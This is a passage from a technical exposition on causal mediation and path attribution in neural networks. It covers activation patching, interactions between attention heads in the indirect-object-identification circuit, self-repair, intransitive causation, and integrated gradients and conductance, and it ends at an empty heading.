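The assumption also fails in the common situation where the treatment affects another variable that influences both the mediator and the outcome. *Non-parametric efficient causal mediation with intermediate confounders* (Díaz, Hejazi and colleagues, 2020) considers this case. The direct and indirect effects still have definite values, but the data generally don't determine them.

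Lok and Bosch avoid mixed settings by looking for a second intervention that changes the mediator just as the treatment does and affects the outcome only through the mediator. If a drug lowers blood pressure, reducing salt by the right amount could lower it equally, and researchers believe that salt affects heart attacks only through blood pressure. The effect of the salt reduction on heart attacks then serves as the drug's PIE, and estimating it requires no outcome data from people who took the drug. Lok and Bosch used this method to predict how much new HIV treatments could achieve by reducing the amount of persistent virus, with data from 124 people who had not received such treatments.

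Identification is even harder for effects along particular paths. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) defines the effect along a chosen set of edges as the total effect of the cause in a modified system, where each node receives current values along the chosen edges and baseline values along all the others. Under this definition, the path-specific effect always has a definite value.

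Avin and colleagues give the example of AZT, an early AIDS drug. It can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Antibiotics, painkillers, pneumonia and AZT itself all affect survival. Working out how AZT would affect survival if antibiotic use stayed as it would be without AZT requires two values for pneumonia. Its direct effect on survival depends on its value with AZT, while antibiotic use depends on its value without AZT. They call such a variable a recanting witness because it takes different values on different paths, like a witness who changes their story. The same question about painkillers requires only one value for headaches, since headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

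A recanting witness is a node that the cause reaches along a chosen path and that leads to the outcome along both a chosen path and an excluded one. Avin and colleagues prove that when there is such a node, the path-specific effect cannot in general be identified, even with data from every possible experiment on the variables. Linear models are an exception.

The proof starts from two imaginary populations, each with three equally common types of individual. In the first population, switching the cause on changes the witness from 0 to 1 in one type and from 1 to 0 in the other two. In the second, it changes the witness from 1 to 0 in one type, while the witness stays at 0 in another type and at 1 in the third. In both populations, the witness equals 1 in two thirds of individuals with the cause off and in one third with it on. Every experiment on the cause and the witness gives the same results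 in both populations, because an experimenter sees each individual under only one setting. But the path-specific effect depends on how often the witness changes, which differs between the populations.

None of this is an obstacle in a network, because an experimenter can patch single edges so that one successor of the witness receives its baseline value and another receives its new value. There is also no statistical uncertainty about the coefficients, since the network's indirect effects can be computed for a fixed input and baseline. When coefficients are estimated from data, Miles and Chambaz show that common tests for a nonzero product have very little power if both coefficients are small. A standard test with a nominal 5% error rate rejects only 0.25% of the time when both are zero. However, the mixed state created by patching may be one that the network never reaches in ordinary use,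 so its exact output may be a poor guide to ordinary behaviour.

### Dividing the interaction

Rerunning a network does not determine how to divide a joint effect among paths. Even with every possible measurement, the division depends on how we define each path's contribution.

In the running example with k = 1, switching h1 to its new value changes y by 6, and then switching h2 changes it by −6. In the opposite order, switching h2 changes y by −4, and then switching h1 changes it by 4. Both decompositions add up to the true total of 0, but they attribute different effects to each path.

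With more mediators, the paths can be switched in many more orders. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues, 2015) considers two mediators, the first of which can affect the second. Four paths lead from cause to outcome: the direct one, one through each mediator alone, and one through both. The effect along each path depends on whether each of the other three is at its baseline or new setting, so it has 2³ = 8 versions, which makes 32 path-specific effects. Choosing one version for each path and adding them gives 4,096 possible sums. Only 24 of these equal the total effect in general, one for each order in which the four paths can be switched.

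With n mediators in sequence there are 2ⁿ paths and (2ⁿ)! orders, so three mediators give 8 paths and 40,320 orders. Daniel and colleagues suggest averaging each path's effect over all the decompositions. This average is the Shapley value with whole paths in place of inputs. In the running example, it is 5 for the path through h1 and −5 for the path through h2. Daniel and colleagues know of no intuitive experiment that this average describes when there are two or more mediators.

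The choice of order matters only if there are interactions. Daniel and colleagues studied heavy drinking and blood pressure in 1,275 Russian men, with body mass index and a liver enzyme as mediators. They estimated a total effect of 7.6 mmHg. The part through the enzyme alone ranged from 2.9 to 3.1 mmHg across its eight versions, and the direct part ranged from 5.1 to 5.3 mmHg. Since the evidence for interactions was weak, all 24 decompositions gave nearly the same results.

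In 2014 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed an alternative for a single mediator, a four-way decomposition that reports interaction separately from mediation. It requires a reference level r for the mediator. The controlled direct effect is the effect of the cause with the mediator fixed at r. The reference interaction is the change in the cause's effect when the mediator moves from r to its baseline value. The other two components are the mediated interaction and the PIE. The table gives the formulas for the linear model with an interaction and the values for the running example with k = 1 and h1 as the mediator.

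| Component | Formula | r = 0 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | θ1 + θ3·r | −4 | −5 |
| Reference interaction | θ3·(β0 − r) | 0 | 1 |
| Mediated interaction | β1·θ3 | −2 | −2 |
| Pure indirect effect | β1·θ2 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | | 0 | 0 |

VanderWeele applied the method to a genetic variant associated with both smoking and lung cancer. People with two copies had an estimated 77% higher risk of lung cancer than people with none. Of those 77 percentage points, 30 came from the controlled direct effect with smoking set to zero, and 42 from the reference interaction, meaning that the variant does more harm in people who would smoke anyway. The mediated interaction accounted for about 3 points and the pure indirect effect for about 1, so very little of the extra risk came from the variant making people smoke more. The estimates were imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval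 of 11 to 73 points for the reference interaction.

For a single individual, the reference interaction is zero if r equals the mediator's own baseline value, as *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* points out. The same holds for a single pair of runs of a network, so an experimenter who fixes a component at its baseline activation has only three terms to report. Fixing the component at zero or at its average over a dataset generally makes the reference interaction nonzero. In the last column of the table, this changes the measured direct effect from −4 to −5, although the network and both inputs are the same.

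## Interaction and redundancy measured inside transformers

In the running example, the constant k sets the size of the interaction between the hidden units. A trained transformer has no such constant, so researchers have to measure its interactions. Every component can interact with what the residual stream carries around it. For a head, this includes the outputs of earlier layers and of the other heads in the same layer. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* calls everything that goes around a component in this way the "bypass".

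When the input changes, a transformer component's output and the residual stream that bypasses it both change, and the two changes are added together. Because the later layers are nonlinear, the component's effect can depend on what the bypass carries. The stream just before the component is also a recanting witness, since it reaches the output both through the component and around it. The assumption that a transformer component has no interactions therefore needs checking.

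### Patching in both directions

The check is to measure both the PIE and the NIE by patching. In a transformer, the baseline is usually a corrupted version of a clean input that the model handles correctly. Patching a clean activation into the corrupted run, called "denoising", gives the PIE. The reverse patch, called "noising", gives the NIE.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* proves that the mediated interaction, the gap between the two effects, has a simple form when the later layers compute a smooth function:

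interaction = δ_C · H · δ_B

Here δ_C is the change in the component's output, δ_B is the change in its bypass, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the final output with respect to the stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. The PIE and NIE both add up the output's slope in the direction δ_C, but the PIE keeps the bypass at baseline while the NIE uses its new value. Their difference is the change in slope as the bypass moves, which second derivatives measure. The interaction is therefore no larger than the length of δ_C times the length of δ_B times the greatest curvature in the region. It is zero if the component or the bypass doesn't change, or if their effects on the output are additive.

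In the running example with k = 1, h1 changes by 2, h2 changes by −1, and the mixed second derivative of y is 1. Their product is −2, the same mediated interaction as before.

The gap varies widely between tasks. For each task, the paper ranked all the attention heads in a model by mean NIE and again by mean PIE, using exact patching rather than the gradient approximations that many circuit methods use. In GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, the rank correlation was 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the clean and corrupted inputs differ in a single word, and 0.513 for completing a date range with a later year. In larger models, it fell to 0.15 on a task about names (described below) and 0.10 on the date task.

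The paper attributes the high correlations to similar inputs, which keep δ_C and δ_B small. This would also explain why an earlier gender-bias study, which swapped one pronoun, found the two effects nearly equal and assumed no interaction. But the standard date task changes only the last two digits of the first year, so similar wording doesn't guarantee a small interaction. The bound depends on how far the activations move and how curved the later computation is.

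### Heads that look important in only one direction

The names task is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". The output is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", and the corrupted prompt uses the same template with new names, none of which repeats. In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues described a circuit for this task consisting of 26 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. Several heads detect that a name repeats. Their outputs feed "S-inhibition" heads, which make "name mover" heads attend less to the repeated name, and the name movers copy the remaining name to the output. A few "negative name movers" lower the logit for the correct name.

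The table gives averages over 1,000 prompt pairs, with each head's rank among all 144 in brackets. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9.

| Head | Role | PIE | Interaction | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| L5H5 | Detects repetition | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
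| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

Restoring L9H9 alone increases support for the correct answer more than restoring any other head, but removing it from the clean run reduces that support by only about a ninth as much. L9H6 ranks second by PIE and third from last by NIE. L5H5 shows the opposite pattern. Restoring it to the corrupted run has almost no effect, because the heads it works with have no repeated name to process, but removing it from the clean run has a large effect. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the PIE varies so much across prompts that its standard deviation is larger than its mean.

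### Patching several components at once

The PIE and NIE of every head are not enough to predict the effect of patching several heads together. The joint effect of noising a set of heads is the sum of their NIEs plus a cross-interaction term for every subset of two or more heads, and a set of 26 heads has about 67 million such subsets.

Interaction terms can be large enough to reverse whether a group of heads appears to help or hurt. Ablating the 26 circuit heads lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help while the circuit is intact, since ablating them alone lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit heads are ablated, the remaining heads push the model towards the wrong name, and ablating them too raises the logit difference by about 1.1.

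The sign of a cross-interaction depends on how the components are related. If one head supplies information that another uses, ablating either reduces what the other contributes, so the joint loss is smaller than the sum of the separate losses. If two components do overlapping work, the joint loss is larger than that sum. In the date task, ablating the second MLP of GPT-2 small causes a loss of 0.374 and ablating the third causes a loss of 0.517, but ablating both causes a loss of 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate losses.

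Edges interact in the same way. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* shows that, for small changes, the interaction between two edges entering one component is approximately the product of the two changes and the second derivative at their shared input. The two edges' separate scores therefore don't generally add up to the effect of changing both.

Benchmarks can hide this problem. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers compiled from short programs with a tool called Tracr, because the program determines the correct circuit. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* found no interaction for any component or input in 99 of 129 compiled programs. In the other 30, there was no interaction in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction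 can arise only when an operation combines the patched variable with something else that has changed, for example by comparing two counts. A method that scores components one at a time can therefore do well on these models and fail on a trained transformer, where variables share the stream.

### When A affects B and B affects C, but A doesn't affect C

Tracing influence through a network also tempts people to assume that dependence is transitive: if A affects B and B affects C, then A must affect C. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that this inference is generally unsafe in neural networks. A standard philosophical counterexample shows how it can fail. A man plans to press a detonator with his right hand, but a dog bites that hand, so he uses his left. The bomb explodes either way. The computer scientist Halpern, in *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be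 Transitive*, writes the story as equations:

press = bite + 1

bomb = 1 if press is 1 or 2, and 0 if press is 0

Press is 1 if he presses the button with his right hand, 2 if he uses his left, and 0 if he doesn't press it. In the story, bite = 1, press = 2 and bomb = 1. Without the bite, press would be 1. If press were 0, the bomb would not explode. So the bite affects the press and the press affects the bomb, but the bomb explodes whether or not the dog bites.

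A path product can make the same mistake. Changing the bite by 1 changes the press by 1. Changing the press from 2 to 0 changes the bomb by 1, or ½ per unit, so the product is ½ although the true effect is 0. The two scores describe different changes, because the dog can only move the press between 1 and 2. Over that range, the second score is 0 and the product is correct. In a single chain with no other routes, scores measured over matching changes always multiply correctly, because the intermediate change cancels:

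(change in press / change in bite) × (change in bomb / change in press) = change in bomb / change in bite

Matching the changes isn't enough when there is a second route. In another of Halpern's examples, a doctor treats a patient on Monday, so a second doctor doesn't treat him on Tuesday. One dose is harmless and two are lethal. Monday's treatment prevents Tuesday's, and the absence of Tuesday's treatment keeps the patient alive. But Monday's treatment doesn't explain his survival, since without it he would have received one dose on Tuesday and lived. In numbers,

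tuesday = 1 − monday

doses = monday + tuesday = 1

The direct path from Monday's treatment to the number of doses contributes 1, and the path through Tuesday contributes −1. Adding both gives the right answer of 0, while following only the path through Tuesday gives −1.

Halpern proves that causation is transitive if two conditions both hold. Every possible value of the middle variable must be reachable by changing the first variable. This fails in the dog bite example because the press variable is never 0, whether or not the dog bites. The middle variable must also lie on every path from the first variable to the last, which fails in the two doctors example.

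Mueller considers both conditions unlikely to hold for neurons or heads. One neuron rarely controls another completely, and the number of paths around any neuron grows quickly with depth. Mueller suggests that chains would be transitive if the middle node were the entire residual vector, since everything must pass through it. But the chain from the dog to the bomb fails even though the press lies on the only path between them. A bottleneck rules out other routes, but the first variable may still not move the middle one far enough to matter.

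Local links are still worth studying even when their effect on the output is small. Mueller examined a circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M. In the published circuit, a layer 3 feature that represents "the next item" had no incoming edges. Mueller then used that feature's activation as the target, instead of the model's output, and found a chain of earlier features. Those in the first layer detected particular numbers, those in the next detected sequences of numbers, and those after that detected increasing sequences. The original method had missed this chain because it kept only components with a measurable effect on the output.

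### Isolating one path

Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, addresses the same puzzle in philosophy with a method close to those now used on networks. He accepts that causation is not transitive and proposes testing one route at a time, by changing the candidate cause while holding every intermediate variable off the route at its actual value. If the outcome changes, the route is "active" and the candidate counts as a cause.

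Hitchcock applies the test to a trainee assassin who shoots a victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee doesn't. The death doesn't depend on the trainee's shot, because the supervisor would have fired. But if we hold fixed that the supervisor doesn't shoot, the death does depend on the trainee's shot, so the shot caused the death. The dog bite has only one route to the explosion, so there is nothing to hold fixed. The bomb would have exploded without the bite, so the bite is not a cause.

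The test holds variables fixed, so it can't block a direct arrow. When it is applied to the route from Monday's treatment through Tuesday's to the number of doses, there is no other intermediate variable to hold. Changing Monday's treatment therefore also changes the number of doses directly, and the total stays at 1. To isolate the route through Tuesday, an experimenter must intervene on the edges, so that Tuesday's doctor responds as if Monday's treatment had not happened but Monday's dose still counts, which makes the total 2.

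Path patching makes this kind of intervention in a transformer. Kevin Wang's team introduced it for the IOI circuit, using four forward passes to measure one edge. But the component at the end of that edge may pass the change on to the logits by many routes, and the measured effect includes all of them.

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, keep the change on a single path from the input embedding to the logits. For a path through components a, b and c, they compute

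Δ_a = new output of a − original output of a

Δ_b = f_b(x_b + Δ_a) − f_b(x_b)

Δ_c = f_c(x_c + Δ_b) − f_c(x_c)

Here f_b is the function that b computes and x_b is its input in the ordinary run; f_c and x_c are defined the same way for c. The new output of a is either zero or the output a produces on another input. The procedure adds Δ_c only to the final stream, just before the logits, so the change travels by no other route.

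In a linear network, each step along a path multiplies the change by a weight, so the path's effect is the product of its weights times the change in input. With interactions, each path's isolated effect is still exact, but these effects may not sum to the total effect. In the running example with k = 1, resetting each path to baseline gives NIEs of 4 and −6, which sum to −2, while the total effect is 0. The next section gives a different definition of path contributions, under which they always sum to the total.

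There are also far too many paths to test. Brunello and colleagues search backwards from the logits and extend a partial path only if its contribution exceeds a threshold. This assumes that a complete path contributes no more than its final part, which can be false when contributions cancel. For example, if one path into a head contributes 5 and another −5, the head's net contribution is 0 and the search drops both paths.

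On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the search recovered 97.5% of the components in the known circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. On a benchmark that measures how well circuits preserve the model's performance, the method scored 2.24, close to the best score of 2.30 and far above 0.25 for a random circuit. On the newer model Qwen-2.5, it scored only 0.35, against 1.63 for the best method and 0.28 for a random circuit. Brunello and colleagues suspect that the search covered too little of the larger graph. Because the benchmark scores edges, they had to sum the path scores on each edge, so the results don't show how accurate the individual path scores are.

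Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, try to separate the paths that meet inside an MLP. An MLP receives the sum of the incoming stream and the attention output, so they write

MLP(attention + stream) = MLP(attention) + MLP(stream) + compensation

A ReLU that receives 2 from attention and −1 from the residual stream outputs 1. This exactly equals the sum of its outputs for each input alone, 2 and 0, and a compensation term of −1. That term is the interaction between the two inputs, measured from a baseline of zero, and the paths leave it out. Deleting the few hundred paths associated with a skill changed almost all of GPT-2 small's predictions on examples of that skill, while deleting 500 random paths had much less effect. This shows that the selected paths matter, but it doesn't establish that their effects are separate.

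### Redundancy and self-repair

Philosophers call redundancy "overdetermination" when each of several causes is sufficient by itself. Each cause then has an NIE of 0 but a nonzero PIE, so Mueller recommends activating components as well as ablating them. In 2024 Mueller acknowledged that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, because contributions usually add, so each component has some measurable effect. L9H9's large PIE and small NIE look like a partial case, although other kinds of interaction could produce the same pattern.

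In a related situation called preemption, an active cause suppresses a backup, like the supervisor in Hitchcock's example, that would otherwise take over. Researchers can find the backup by ablating the active cause first. When Kevin Wang's team ablated the name movers in the IOI circuit, other heads began to contribute more to the correct answer. The team labelled eight of them "backup name movers", though only four behaved like name movers. Later studies found similar compensation elsewhere and gave it names such as the "Hydra effect" and "self-repair". The most systematic of them concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

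Recent measurements in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* found that three of the four backup heads resembling name movers have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are ablated. Some of the other backup heads do respond to the ablation. The natural indirect effect of L10H2 rises from 0.05 to 0.31, and that of L11H2 goes from −0.36 to 0.24, changing from harmful to helpful. Kevin Wang's team measured direct effects and replaced activations with averages, so its results don't necessarily conflict with these.

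Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent repair comes from opposition that was already present before the ablation. Suppose a component adds 3 to the output directly, and a later component responds to it by subtracting 1. Ablating the first component lowers the output by 2, because it removes both the 3 and the later component's response. Someone who expected a loss of 3 might conclude that the later component had repaired a third of the damage. The effect is ordinary cancellation, which the path products of 3 and −1 predict correctly.

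They tested the idea on four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. The experimenters moved these neurons in steps from their normal value (λ = 1), through a neutral midpoint (λ = 0), to their value for the opposite answer (λ = −1). At each step they measured the contribution of later components. A backup that switches on would stay flat and then rise. What they found was close to a straight line:

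contribution = constant + γ·λ

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these had a negative slope, meaning that they counteracted the signal. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two values in between with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Beyond λ = −1 the responses levelled off. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, all with negative slopes. But the 81 components came from a list chosen for weights that promote or suppress words for "true" and "false". The result is strong evidence for standing opposition in these tasks, but weaker evidence that all self-repair works this way.

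*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that as ten retrieval heads were removed from Pythia-410M one at a time, the heads that suppress copying almost completely stopped suppressing it, as Ahmad and colleagues would predict. The net contribution of the backup heads also increased. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected backup heads did not reproduce this increase, so the signal must reach the backups at least partly by other routes. An explanation that included only the direct connections would miss those routes.

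Components also oppose each other without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers tended to write partly opposite vectors, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. When they varied the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. A layer's direct contribution can therefore overstate how much of its output survives. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, so the many studies of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small may be of little use for understanding it.

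### Interaction as evidence about function

One way to remove interaction from the scores is to report only PIEs. In the IOI circuit, eight of the nine heads that detect the repeated name then rank outside the top 26, although the clean run relies on them. Ranking by NIE keeps all nine in the top 26, but the four backup heads that resemble name movers drop from 4th–12th place to 15th–128th.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* argues that researchers should report the interaction alongside the other scores, as some epidemiologists do. The interaction measures how much a component's effect depends on the rest of the network, and computing it takes only one more patched run per component. In the IOI circuit, heads with the same role mostly have interactions of the same sign. The name movers have negative interactions, which means they matter less when the rest of the network has the clean input.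 The S-inhibition heads and the heads that detect repetition have positive interactions, because they need the rest of the circuit to have an effect.

The sign of an interaction doesn't identify what a head interacts with, since the negative name movers also have positive interactions, but for a different reason. Ablating an S-inhibition head makes the repetition detectors less useful and the negative name movers less harmful. Without L8H6, for example, the NIE of L10H7 shrinks from −1.25 to −0.62. These results also depend on the corrupted prompt. When it swaps the two names instead of introducing new ones, the interactions nearly vanish, and ranking by NIE then leaves all four "induction" heads, which help detect the repetition, out of the top 26.

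The IOI circuit is an unusually favourable case because its heads fall into distinct groups, whose roles Kevin Wang's team had already established by ablating heads together. In another model, interactions measured one head at a time can suggest which groups to test, but researchers still have to test them.

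## Multiplying derivatives: the chain rule and integrated path contributions

Interactions matter less as changes get smaller. In the running example with k = 1, moving x from 0 to 0.01 changes h1 by 0.02 and h2 by −0.01. Adding the two path products gives a predicted rise in y of 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02. The interaction h1·h2 is −0.0002, so the true rise is 0.0198 and the prediction is off by about 1%. With a step of 0.001, the error is about 0.1%. In the limit of infinitely small changes, the path rule becomes the chain rule of calculus, which is exact in any differentiable network, no matter how strongly its parts interact.

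### The chain rule as a path rule

The derivative of an output with respect to any earlier node is the sum, over all the paths between them, of the products of the local derivatives:

dy/dx = Σ (over paths) Π (over edges on the path) local derivative

*Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (Du, Torroba Hennigen et al., 2023) credits this form of the rule to Bauer (1974). The rule looks like Wright's, except that the edge scores depend on the state of the network. In the running example with k = 1, the slope of y is 3 + h2 with respect to h1 and 4 + h1 with respect to h2. Since h1 = 2x and h2 = −x, the path products are 2(3 − x) through h1 and −(4 + 2x) through h2.

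| x | Path through h1 | Path through h2 | Sum (slope of y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | −6 | −2 |

The products at x = 0 equal the two pure indirect effects from the mediation section, and those at x = 1 equal the two natural indirect effects. They are equal because, in this example, each hidden unit is linear in x, and y is linear in each hidden unit when the other is held fixed. In most networks, products of slopes only approximate these effects.

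Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes derivatives during training, evaluates the sum without listing the paths. It starts at the output and works backwards. At each node, it multiplies the derivative already computed for each successor by the slope of the connecting edge, then adds the results. Its running time therefore grows with the number of edges, not the number of paths.

### Why one derivative cannot predict a large change

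Moving x from 0 to 1 leaves y at 0. The derivative at x = 0 predicts a rise of 2, and the derivative at x = 1 predicts a fall of 2. Each slope is correct at its own point, but neither holds over the whole interval.

The error can be much worse when a function flattens out. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so multiplying it by the change in x gives x no credit, although x caused the entire rise. Thresholds can also cause the opposite error. In the ReLU example from the mediation section, the slopes at the end of the change gave twice the true effect.

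One remedy is to replace each derivative with a slope measured over the full change, as in DeepLIFT, which the next section covers. The other is to divide the full change into many small ones, apply the chain rule to each, and add up the results.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues took the second approach in a method called Integrated Gradients. It moves all the inputs together in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x. At a fraction α of the way, the input is x′ + α(x − x′). The attribution to input i is its total change multiplied by the average derivative along the line:

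IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i dα

Here F is the network's output, and the derivative is taken at each point on the line. The result is complete because the output changes over each small step by the sum of each input's derivative times its small change, and adding up the steps gives the full change in output. In the flattening example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying it by the input's change of 2 gives the correct total of 1.

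When there are several inputs, their attributions depend on how the inputs move together. For the product of two inputs that both go from 0 to 1, each derivative equals the other input, which averages ½ along the path. Integrated Gradients therefore gives each input ½, the same as its Shapley value. The two methods disagree when the function is the minimum of two inputs, one going from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is smaller at every point after the start, while Shapley values give each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues regard the choice between these answers as somewhat subjective.

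### Conductance: attribution through a hidden unit

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended the method to hidden units. They use the chain rule at every point on the line to split the derivative according to which unit of a layer it passes through, and then integrate the part belonging to each unit. They call the result the unit's conductance:

conductance of unit h = Σ (over inputs i) (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h)·(∂h/∂x_i) dα

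In a network without skip connections, the conductances in any one layer add up to the full change in output. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that conductance is equivalent to Integrated Gradients on the hidden layer itself, if the integral follows the values the hidden units actually take. This equivalence makes conductance much easier to compute. It also explains the name, since conductance measures how much of the change in output flows through a unit.

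Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with ablation on 100 images in an Inception image classifier. The drop in the output after ablating a filter had a correlation of 0.79 with the filter's conductance, and 0.92 with its activation multiplied by the gradient at the input. They had expected the test to favour the activation-times-gradient score, because ablating one filter at a time is much like measuring a slope at the actual input. Ablating a filter while leaving everything else intact measures an NIE, whereas conductance averages over states in which the other filters have only partly changed. In the running example, the gradient at x = 1 gives h1 a score of 4, equal to its NIE, while its conductance is 5.

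Conductance did better when they removed several filters together. When they removed filters in order of conductance, the predicted label changed after an average of 3.7 of the 5,484 filters in the layers they studied. They also tried a score that averages the gradient along the line but omits the change in the unit's activation. Removing the top ten filters by that score changed the label for only 5 of the 100 images. They did not report the corresponding figure for activation times gradient, so the test doesn't show which of the two best scores finds the more important groups.

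### Integrating the whole path product

The same idea works for complete paths. At each point on the line, the chain rule gives a product for every path. Integrating each product gives the path's contribution:

contribution of path p = ∫₀¹ (product of the local derivatives along p) × (dx/dα) dα

The last factor is the rate at which the path's starting input changes. The contributions of all the paths add up to the change in output, because at every point on the line the path products add up to the derivative.

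In the running example with k = 1, the contributions are

through h1: ∫₀¹ 2(3 − α) dα = 6 − 1 = 5

through h2: ∫₀¹ −(4 + 2α) dα = −4 − 1 = −5

They sum to 0, the true change, because each path receives half of the interaction of −2.

These contributions are also the Shapley values from the mediation section. If each path gets its own copy of the input, x1 for the path through h1 and x2 for the path through h2, the output becomes 6·x1 − 4·x2 − 2·x1·x2, which is linear in each copy separately. Liu and colleagues point out that path contributions always equal Shapley values when the output has this form, a result that goes back to Owen's 1972 work on cooperative games. Otherwise the two can differ, as they do when the output is the smaller of two inputs.

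Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) had already used this kind of path score in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads text word by word and stores information in memory cells. The paper studied how an LSTM chooses between "run" and "runs" after a phrase such as "the boys behind the tree". The baseline was the midpoint between the embeddings of "boy" and "boys", so only the noun's grammatical number changed.

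The same type of path carried the largest positive contribution in every kind of sentence tested. It led into a memory cell in the second layer and stayed there until the verb. In sentences with a phrase between the subject and the verb, this one path out of almost 7,000 carried 5–10% of the total positive contribution. Setting the units where it enters the two layers to their average values reduced accuracy from 87% to 51%, about the level of guessing. Doing the same for the corresponding path from the intervening noun raised accuracy to 93%, since a singular noun such as "tree" can mislead the model about a plural subject. But setting a unit to its average blocks every path through it, so the experiment confirms that these units matter without isolating the effect of the single path.

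Transformers have too many paths to list in this way. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) instead scores a "pattern", which fixes a few nodes and includes every path that passes through all of them. The chain rule gives the pattern's score from the derivatives between successive nodes, so the individual paths never need to be computed. A greedy search adds one node per layer, choosing the one that keeps the score highest. When the search chose between the attention heads and the skip connection in each layer, 75.4% of the nodes it chose were skip connections, which an explanation based only on attention weights would miss.

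To test the patterns, Lu and colleagues kept only the chosen token representations in each layer and set all the others to zero. On four tests of subject–verb agreement, accuracy stayed at 96–100%, compared with 88–93% for nodes chosen by conductance and 49–63% for nodes chosen by multiplying attention weights. Accuracy fell to 56–70% when they narrowed each pattern to a single head or skip connection per layer. On a test of whether reflexive pronouns match in gender, the reduced model scored 99% and the full model only 73%, because the search had kept the patterns of words that supported the correct answer and removed evidence that misled the full model. High accuracy after ablation therefore doesn't show that a pattern reproduces what the model does.

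### Why the order of averaging and multiplying matters

Path contributions multiply the local derivatives at each point and then average the products. Averaging each derivative first and then multiplying the averages generally gives a different result, though it would be more convenient because an analyst could score each layer once and combine the scores later. Ancona and colleagues note that the chain rule does not hold in general for average gradients.

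Take a single chain with h = x² and y = h², and let x move from 0 to 1. The slope of h is 2x, which averages 1. The slope of y with respect to h is 2h = 2x², which averages ⅔. The averages multiply to ⅔, but y actually rises by 1. Multiplying first gives 4x³, whose average is 1, the correct answer. The difference is the covariance of the two slopes:

average of (U × V) = (average of U) × (average of V) + covariance of U and V

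In this example, both slopes grow as x grows, so their covariance is positive, and dropping it loses ⅓ of the effect. The same error arose in the mediation section, where the averages were over many cases. Here they are over stages of a single change, so the error can occur even when explaining one network's response to one input.

In a single chain, we can fix the error by averaging the second slope as h moves evenly from 0 to 1. The average of 2h is then 1, and the product 1 × 1 is correct. The product is always correct in a single chain when the scores cover matching changes, but this fix can fail when several units feed into one.

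Suppose h1 = x1, h2 = x2² and y = h1·h2, and both inputs move from 0 to 1. The table compares three ways of calculating the contributions.

| Method | Path from x1 | Path from x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average each slope along the input line, then multiply | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| Integrate each layer along its own straight line, then multiply | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Multiply the slopes at each point, then integrate | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

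The first method is not complete because it omits a covariance term of 1/6. The second method gets the total right but divides it differently from Integrated Gradients on the whole network. When the inputs move in a straight line, the hidden units follow a curve, with h2 lagging behind h1. Integrating the second layer along its own straight line ignores this lag. Complete layer scores can therefore produce the right total but the wrong shares, if the aim is to match attribution through the whole network.

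### Layer-wise integrated gradients

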